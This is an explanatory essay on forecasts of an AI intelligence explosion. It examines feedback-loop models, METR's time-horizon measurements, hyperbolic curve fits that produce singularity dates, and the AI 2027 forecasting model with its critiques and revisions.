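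To reach infinity in a finite time, the generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If the nth generation takes 60/n days, the generations last 60, 30, 20, 15 days and so on. These times approach zero, but their sum is infinite. Solomonoff's computers do reach infinity in a finite time, because each doubling takes half as long as the last.

Eth and Davidson also respond to the objection that training a new model takes months. They argue that developers can use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and make the model ten times larger. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, they write, training times could eventually approach zero. Ord's condition is stricter, because the terms of the 60/n series also approach zero and the series still has no blow-up date.

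Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developers can improve scaffolding in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fast loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower parts also change.

Growth can still be extremely fast when generation time has a lower limit. Suppose the first generation takes 100 days, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and each improves A by 20%. Without a lower limit, A becomes infinite on day 1,000. If no generation can take less than a day, the shortening ends around day 990, when A is about 3,000 times its starting level. A then grows by 20% a day, doubling in less than four days, until it approaches some other limit.

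Ord describes this as four phases: exponential growth at human speed, superexponential growth while the generation time falls, exponential growth at machine speed, and levelling off. His analysis therefore weakens the case for a blow-up date much more than the case for a dangerous speed-up. The conclusion depends on the generation time, and he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report theirs.

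### Efficiency is different from intelligence

In L = CA, better software increases the amount of research labour but not its quality, so Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". He regards it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but notes that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

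*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the same assumption as implausible. If only the total amount of research labour counts, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research that AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

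Because of this distinction, weak links can still limit research output. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with σ = 0.5. Even with unlimited AI efficiency, research output could then reach at most 10 times its level without AI, or 100 times if human researchers moved all their effort to the remaining tasks. A self-sustaining loop would have to extend AI's abilities to those tasks as well as make it more efficient. A value of r estimated from efficiency data doesn't show whether AI would gain those abilities.

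Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within software. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI eliminates the computing needs of one, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also improved the other process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as whether a change makes a program run faster, and less with harder questions such as how to design a new model.

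AI research could speed up without a matching change elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that businesses pay for. A system could become superhuman at improving algorithms while a lack of suitable training data held back its broader capabilities. Ord similarly points out that reinforcement learning has worked best on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Even unlimited computing power might not make a system trained this way good at work without clear right answers.

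### How strong the loop is now

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam published a sceptical estimate on Noahpinion. He calculates that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". This conclusion depends on the loop's present strength, which works out to about 0.1 to 0.2 if the threshold is 1.

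Naam points to OpenAI's records of its own research, in which its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. He expects a recent model to achieve the same success rate on standard coding benchmarks with tasks of about four hours, around 16 times as long. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none on its own.

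These figures are good evidence that AI research still depends on people. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because a tool that needs frequent help can still save its users a lot of time. They also don't show how returns would change once AI needed no help. Naam expects returns to diminish, with each gain in capability producing a smaller speed-up while further progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. He acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

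The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. According to Noahpinion, they show that AI progress has accelerated but each unit has cost more than the last. They estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

Their conclusion depends on b, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. A positive b rules out self-sustaining acceleration only if it exceeds a. In Eth and Davidson's example of explosive growth, each doubling needs 50% more papers than the last. Spending is an imperfect measure of research effort, since wages and the price of computing power move differently. Cunningham and colleagues note that there is no standard price index for converting AI research spending into a quantity of research.

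The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the opposite case, which Noahpinion also reports. He expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years because computers could check the answers and provide endless practice. He estimates that one automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, since AI systems work about ten times as fast as people and never stop.

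Patel's figure is about L, the amount of research labour. A fiftyfold increase could greatly speed up progress, and making researchers faster leads to less duplicated work than adding more of them. But a one-time jump in L doesn't change r, so progress wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating. The comparison with mathematics is more relevant, because it suggests that AI might soon take over the research tasks that still need people. The comparison is weakest for experiments that take weeks to run, since a proof checker gives results immediately.

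Cunningham and colleagues make the most explicit calculation. They ask whether AI progress could speed up with no growth in human labour, training computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- the returns to research, measured like r as the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the percentage increase in research effort from a given gain in AI capability
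- the gain in AI capability from a given percentage improvement in algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Given existing estimates for the other numbers, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them.

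If each point raises research productivity by 15%, a gain of five points doubles it. At 9% a point, doubling takes eight points. By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, so a less than twofold increase would be enough. Naam's figure, published in the same month, also implies that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but by that figure the loop would need at least a fivefold increase in strength.

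Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion depends on the 9% figure, which is based on weak data. Engineers may misjudge how much time AI saves them, and faster coding isn't the same as faster research. The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues stress the "vast uncertainty" in their data and model and find that the return per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

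Faster progress alone wouldn't show that the loop had crossed the threshold. METR, which tests AI systems, has reported such a speed-up at Anthropic, but better tools can speed up research without making each further gain larger. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how much AI companies spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

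## Singularity dates fitted to AI benchmark trends

Some forecasters fit a curve directly to public test scores without modeling how AI research works, as von Foerster and his colleagues did with population. These forecasters usually use METR's time horizon, which the AI 2027 forecasts also use.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks can't support a long trend line, because AI systems soon score close to 100% and the next benchmark has a different scale. METR puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing people on them. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original mix of tasks, which ranged from 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts make progress within eight hours.

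According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

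A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent may finish them in minutes. The agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table uses rounded values from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and METR's own figure for the last model.

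| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Higher figures are extrapolations. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that shows the best models at 30–40 hours. Todd calculated that range from Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

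### Why the longest values are uncertain

METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't in order to locate the 50% point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left few tasks to set an upper limit on the estimate. Its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at recent rates. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, noticed that Opus 4.6 is almost exactly on the earlier trend at 80% success.

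The human times are least reliable for the same long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that these times are more often guessed than measured. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

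Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This uneven difficulty doesn't account for the recent speed-up. By Lee's figures, models took 21 months to cross the easy stretch, from GPT-4 to o1, and then their time horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months.

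METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, since they are self-contained and a computer can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that these contrived tasks, timed on a small and biased sample of people, reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The gap between coding benchmarks and OpenAI's own research tasks partly supports him. Naam reports another gap at Google, where AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes. METR's trend, extended with the Epoch Capabilities Index, implies tasks about forty times as long. But performance on real work is also improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

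METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

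### A hyperbola that seemed to fit better

In August 2025, METR had just added GPT-5 to its chart, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. A user of the forum LessWrong who posts as Valentin2026 took METR's 50% horizons and the models' release dates and fitted two curves to them. In *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, the hyperbola is

H = C/(t_S − t)^q

where H is the time horizon and t_S the blow-up date. The alternative was an exponential, H = Ae^(kt). At q = 1 the mean squared error was already a third of the exponential's, and higher values of q reduced it further. The date depended heavily on q.

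| q | Growth exponent p = 1 + 1/q | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 |

The author was amused that the date for q = 3 almost matches the 1960 population date. An infinite horizon would mean only that AI could do any software task of the kind METR measures. The author warned that such a system might still be unable to make research breakthroughs.

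The comparison was invalid because the two curves had been fitted differently. Another user, gjm, found that the code minimised squared errors in hours for the hyperbola but in the logarithm of hours for the exponential. Either method is legitimate. A factor-of-two error counts equally at every horizon when measured in logarithms, but when measured in hours it counts 14,400 times as much for a two-hour horizon as for a one-minute one. The exponential was fitted to minimise proportional errors but judged on errors in hours, which depend almost entirely on the newest models.

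When gjm fitted both curves in the same way, the result reversed.

| Curve | Errors minimised in | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, as in the post | Logarithms | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola with q = 2, as in the post | Hours | 0.21 |
| Exponential, refitted | Hours | 0.11 |
| Hyperbola, refitted | Logarithms | 6.9 |

(In a first comment, gjm gave 0.14 for the hyperbola in hours, still worse than the exponential.) Valentin2026 accepted the correction and added it to the top of the post.

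The original results already showed that the near date came from a limit on q and that the data favoured a later one. The hyperbola's error kept falling until q reached 40, where p is 1.025 and the curve is almost an exponential. Continuing the table at the same spacing would put the blow-up date for that q in the mid-2040s. The author kept q at 3 or below for two reasons other than fit. Comparable exponents in physics are usually close to 1, and METR's Nikola Jurkovic had supposedly said that an AI able to do month-long tasks could do any cognitive task, so the infinity should follow soon after. Jurkovic replied that he hadn't meant this.

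### How the two curves fared

Models released since then provide an out-of-sample test. The forecasts below are calculated from gjm's exponential, which doubles every four and a half months, and from the post's figures for q = 3.

| Date | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 3 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (GPT-5.2) | 4.3 hours | 5.8 hours | About 6 hours |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5.6 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
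| 15 November 2026 | 24 hours | Infinite | |

For half a year, the discredited hyperbola forecast better than the exponential. The exponential's forecasts were too low partly because METR changed its task set, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon to about three hours, and the interval for Opus 4.6 includes both forecasts. Still, growth was probably faster than the exponential predicted. But the hyperbola's predicted singularity did not occur. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Like the population formula, the hyperbola was useful for a while, when its blow-up date was still far off.

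METR compared curves in March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects curves that level off because the data show no slowdown yet, and without one, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. gjm ran into the same difficulty. An S-shaped curve and a double exponential (an exponential of an exponential) both fitted about as well as the plain exponential, but the S-shaped curve predicted much slower growth and the double exponential much faster growth.

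*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) argued for levelling off by fitting an S-curve, h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂), to METR's horizons, where d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. The fit puts recent progress on the nearly straight middle part of the curve. The paper minimised squared errors without taking logarithms and tested the curve only on the data used to fit it. It appeared on 4 February 2026, just before Opus 4.6. A straight line through Lee's figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 would have given Opus 4.6 about seven and a half hours, well below METR's estimate of 12 but inside its interval. This one model therefore couldn't refute the S-curve. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is stronger evidence against it.

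Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the most careful comparison, fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability, including the logarithm of METR's horizon. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, and none levelled off. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This method tests how well a curve predicts later data, whereas the LessWrong post compared curves by how closely they matched the data used to fit them.

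Three of the four measures showed acceleration. Two separate straight lines fit best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress was two to three times as fast among the reasoning models. For METR's horizon, straight lines on a log scale are exponentials, so the speed-up can be explained without a date at which growth becomes infinite. But several continuously accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a growth rate. People who study the world output record also disagree about whether growth follows one accelerating law or a few separate jumps, but the AI data cover only a few years.

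### An infinite horizon from the choice of measure

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* projects that AI time horizons will reach human level in roughly 2026–2027, using a different definition of the horizon. METR's human testers also fail more often on longer tasks, so the post defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses theirs, beyond which people are more reliable. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The author argues that it grows hyperbolically, partly because a hyperbola scores better on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.

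An infinity is easy to produce with this definition. If the log-odds of success are a − β ln t for both people and AI, the curves cross at

ln t = (a_AI − a_human)/(β_AI − β_human)

As the AI curve becomes as flat as the human one, the denominator goes to zero and the crossing point goes to infinity, even if the model's success rates have improved only modestly. One comment in the discussion is headed *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, or about 840,000 years. The author concedes that the horizons are quite sensitive to the human data, but says a stronger human baseline only moves the human-level date from early to late 2026. Matching METR's testers on METR's tasks would be an important result, but it would happen at ordinary, finite success rates, as in Ord's example of the machine that stops making mistakes.

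### A Tuesday in 2034

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) takes curve fitting to an absurd conclusion, with a date in 2034 calculated to the millisecond and a countdown clock. Pedersen collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys, on a logarithmic scale
- the time between major model releases, inverted so that shorter gaps score higher
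- the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous twelve months
- the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot

He rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and fitted

y = k/(t_s − t) + c

with a separate k and c for each series. For every candidate date t_s, he calculated R², the share of the variation in a series that the curve accounts for. If R² rises to a peak at some date and then falls, the series gets a vote. Only the count of papers had a peak, so it alone set the date.

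The other series failed because a hyperbola with a very distant blow-up date is practically a straight line. The slope of Pedersen's curve is k/(t_s − t)², and the slope's rate of change divided by the slope is 2/(t_s − t), so the estimate of the time left depends on how much the data bend. If the blow-up is eight years after the end of a four-year series, the slope more than doubles over the series. If it is eighty years away, the slope rises by only about 10%, which noise can easily hide. A straight series has no bend, so the best-fitting date is infinitely far away. A search over a limited range of dates will then return the last date in the range, as Pedersen found when he fitted all five series together.

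The results for some of the series were almost inevitable. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they flatten as models improve. After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same singularity date to the millisecond, because MMLU had no influence on it. The Copilot series has only two data points, so a curve with two adjustable constants fits it perfectly for any date.

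The number of publications about emergence did increase faster and faster, but a raw count also rises when researchers publish more about everything, or when a word becomes fashionable. Pedersen reads the result as a singularity in human attention, with machines improving at a constant rate while people panic at an accelerating one. The claim about people is a fair joke about the data. The claim about machines doesn't follow, because a straight line on a logarithmic price scale shows exponential growth, and a test with a maximum score can't show acceleration near the top.

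Pedersen calls the exercise "unhinged" and jokes that he sees no reason to let humility interfere with a good timer. The precise date and the countdown are satirical. However, he correctly explains why most series have no blow-up date, and he seems serious when he argues that layoffs, politics and public trust are already reacting to expectations about AI. He bases that argument on news reports and surveys, so it does not depend on the hyperbolic fit.

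He also explains openly why he chose the formula: "We need a function that hits infinity at a finite time." The LessWrong post likewise began with an equation that reaches infinity at a particular date. An exponential or quadratic curve fitted to the same horizons or paper counts would have no such date, however steep the data. Choosing a hyperbola therefore assumes a singularity, and the data affect only its date, which also depends on the exponent. If Pedersen's formula used (t_s − t)^q, the bend would equal (q + 1)/(t_s − t). The bend that implies a singularity in eight years at q = 1 implies one in twelve years at q = 2 and sixteen at q = 3, so the same papers could support a date of 2034, 2038 or 2042.

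## The AI 2027 forecasting model and its revisions

Valentin2026 and Pedersen each fitted one type of curve and found the point where it goes to infinity. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, instead built a simulation with METR's time horizon as one of its inputs. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the whole economy within a year or two. The group released five research appendices and the simulation code with it, and almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

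AI 2027 describes a faster scenario than its authors' central forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who wrote the prose, told readers to think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, put his own median for the first big milestone at 2030. The authors have since said that the story was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, the years they thought most likely.

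### From a 15-minute horizon to a superhuman coder

That first milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The appendix on when it would arrive contained almost no equations. In mid-2025, the computational physicist titotal published a detailed reconstruction, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after working through the roughly 300 lines of code.

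The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each supplied their own estimates, and the calculation went as follows:

1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.
2. Draw a time for the first doubling. The median was 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.
3. Draw the shape of the curve, with about a 40% chance of exponential growth, a 40% chance of superexponential growth, and otherwise something slower.
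4. Find when the horizon reaches the length needed for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's estimate was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was 10 years, because he wanted to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks.
5. Add a few months for such an AI to become cheap enough.
6. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

The program repeated this many times with fresh random draws, which gave a spread of dates.

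### Why the doublings add up to a fixed date

In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T₀, infinitely many doublings take

T₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T₀/(1 − 0.9) = 10T₀

A first doubling of 4.5 months therefore leads to an infinite horizon after 45 months. Counted from April 2025, that is January 2029. If each doubling is shorter by a fraction α, the total is T₀/α, and the horizon at time t is

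H(t) = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(−q), with q = ln 2/ln(1/(1−α))

This is the same kind of hyperbola that Valentin2026 fitted. At α = 0.1, q is about 6.6 and the growth exponent p is about 1.15. The starting horizon H₀ doesn't appear in T₀/α, so the blow-up date doesn't depend on it. After that date the formula gives nonsense. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

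The simulation stopped at the superhuman coder, so it never used the point where the curve becomes infinite. But the sooner the curve becomes infinite, the less time separates the thresholds before that point. The table shows this for three values of α, using 250 working hours for Jurkovic's threshold and 20,000 for Lifland's, and leaves out steps 5 and 6.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Infinite horizon after | 1.5-month horizon after | 10-year horizon after |
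|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | never | 45 months | 73 months |
| 5% | 90 months | 36 months | 51 months |
| 10% | 45 months | 29 months | 37 months |
| 15% | 30 months | 24 months | 28 months |

Lifland's time-horizon threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. On the exponential curve, getting from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's takes 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes eight months, and at 15% it takes four. The two forecasters could therefore disagree widely about what a superhuman coder requires and still get similar dates.

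The starting time horizon matters just as little. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes requires about 36 extra doublings, but if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the 10-year horizon arrives only eight months later. When a Reddit user, mambo-12345, made this change in the full simulation, the distribution still peaked in mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

α needed a good justification and an error range because it has so much influence on the date, but every superexponential run set it to exactly 10%. Raising α from 5% to 15% moves the date when the time horizon becomes infinite from October 2032 to October 2027. The starting horizon was also fixed, although METR's estimate of it has wide error bars.

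The main argument for a shrinking doubling time was that longer tasks require few new skills. AI 2027 suggested that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step contains roughly six doublings, so if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the second step takes about 0.9⁶, or 53%, as long as the first, which is consistent with that suggestion. But the factor of two was a guess, and titotal doubted it, arguing that an amateur can get through a week-long job with tutorials, while a year-long job takes someone with years of experience.

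The authors also argued that a superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon, then conceded that this might never happen under METR's definition, which counts absolute success rates. Their remaining arguments relied on a recent speed-up in METR's data, which rested on few models, and on the shrinking delay between training and releasing a model. titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

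METR's 11 data points also do not determine the curve's shape. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them, and both matched about equally well. One was the AI 2027 hyperbola, with α at 8.4%, which goes to infinity before 2030. The other gives a horizon of a few months by 2030.

### AI that speeds up its own arrival

Step 6 applies the feedback loop. The program measures the distance to a superhuman coder in months of progress at 2024 speed, then moves forward one day at a time. The speed of algorithmic research starts at about 1.1 and rises towards an assumed final value as progress accumulates. The program averages this speed with that of hardware progress, which stays at 1. If algorithmic research ran five times as fast as in 2024, for example, the average would be 3, and each calendar day would count as three days of progress.

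The speedup applied to every curve, so even the runs labelled exponential were superexponential. In the authors' preferred version of the model, removing the speedup made Lifland's median four years later.

titotal ran the same formula backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The team had set the 2025 speed to 1.1 to match that estimate, without noticing that the formula then made earlier years slower than 1. To get both years right, the speed at the superhuman coder would have to be 1.17, which is hardly a speedup at all. This objection is hard to answer because it needs no view about the future. The formula disagreed with what its own authors believed about the past.

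### The preferred method

When critics raised problems with the horizon method, the forecasters replied that they preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It first forecasts when AI will score 1.5, the estimated level of the best human, on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed for AI's time horizon to reach about half a month of work, and the time needed to close several remaining gaps, such as handling larger and more complex code. With the forecasters' point estimates, the horizon step takes about 18 months and the gaps about 24.

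The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to the RE-Bench scores and assumed that they would level off at 2.0. It reported that a ceiling anywhere between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference, which is unsurprising because all of these ceilings are above the target score of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the scores had already nearly reached it.

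None of this affected the forecast, because the code never used the fitted curve. Each forecaster set a range of dates by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" the estimates. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word after finding the hand-set ranges in one of its tables. titotal still thought the write-up gave readers the wrong impression.

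A separate forecast covered the progression from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The team estimated how long each step would take human researchers working without AI, then divided that time by the speedup they expected from the AI available at that stage. Ten years of human research would take less than five months if AI made research 25 times as fast. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence before the end of the year. Nobody in 2025 could check these speedups against data, because the AI systems expected to produce them didn't exist.

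### Lifland's corrections

The best-known graph of the forecast, a rising curve through METR's data points, was not generated by the model. Its caption gave 15% as the amount by which each doubling gets easier, but the code used 10%. The version on the website showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve look like a better fit. Alexander and Kokotajlo had publicly compared new AI models with versions of this curve as weak evidence for the forecast. After titotal complained, Lifland plotted simulation runs beside the curve and agreed that it did not represent the model.

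Lifland released a revised model in June 2025. He gave α an error range, tested how the results changed under different assumptions and modeled the research speedup in much more detail. His forecast moved about two years later, to a median of 2030 under the preferred method. The chance of superexponential growth at some point rose to about 90%, but in most runs it began only after the horizon had passed a randomly chosen length.

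titotal welcomed the error range but saw no reason for the delayed start, and thought that a model with even more parameters was less credible when so few data points existed to constrain it. titotal's own list of curves that arguably fit the data had six entries, with superhuman coders arriving within a year, in about ten years, or never.

### The new model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced the whole model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages and changes the milestones.

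- **Coding.** This stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecast extends METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It allows for slower growth in chips, investment and staff.
- **Research taste.** Taste here means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete.
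- **Self-improvement.** This leads to top-expert-dominating AI, at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Beyond it lies artificial superintelligence, which is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

The last stage accelerates by itself if AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which is the condition r > 1 applied to the quality of research instead of its quantity. In some simulated runs, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades until more computing power becomes available. Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of following the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance within three years.

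In the new model, full coding automation came three to five years later than in the old one. The forecasters attributed most of this delay to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, the part that titotal had shown to be wrong by running the model backward. They attributed less of it to new evidence about AI. A Japanese trade article, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), instead attributed the delay to power shortages, slow construction of data centres and limited chip supply. The new model allows for such limits, but the forecasters did not name them as the main reason.

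With Lifland's parameters, the model's new forecast for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085.

### Dates for different milestones

The next table lists the forecasts up to November 2026. Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable, because an automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder, and a superhuman AI researcher is a harder one.

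| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Main reason for the change | Data or modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model 2027–2028; Lifland overall 2030 | First version | |
| June 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's model 2030 | Reworked speedup, error range for α | Modelling |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029; Lifland mid-2032 | Smaller speedup before full automation of coding | Mostly modelling |
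| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028; Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's horizons | Mostly data |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April | Coding speedup and revenue added as inputs | Mostly modelling |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo end of 2028; Lifland about 2030 | As above | As above |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 for all authors | METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic | Mostly data |

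(The April update gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032, a few months before the date in the December post.)

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists what changed in the spring. METR had revised its task set and measured new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, reducing that requirement to a third brings the forecast forward by about six months. So up to a third of his roughly 18-month shift came from changing the requirement, which can't be determined from METR's data. A reader noted in the comments that the update's dates now lay between the original ones and those of December.

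By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer wanted to rely mainly on time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* listed two "huge weaknesses" of that approach. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, which leads to vastly different dates. titotal had made much the same complaint fourteen months earlier.

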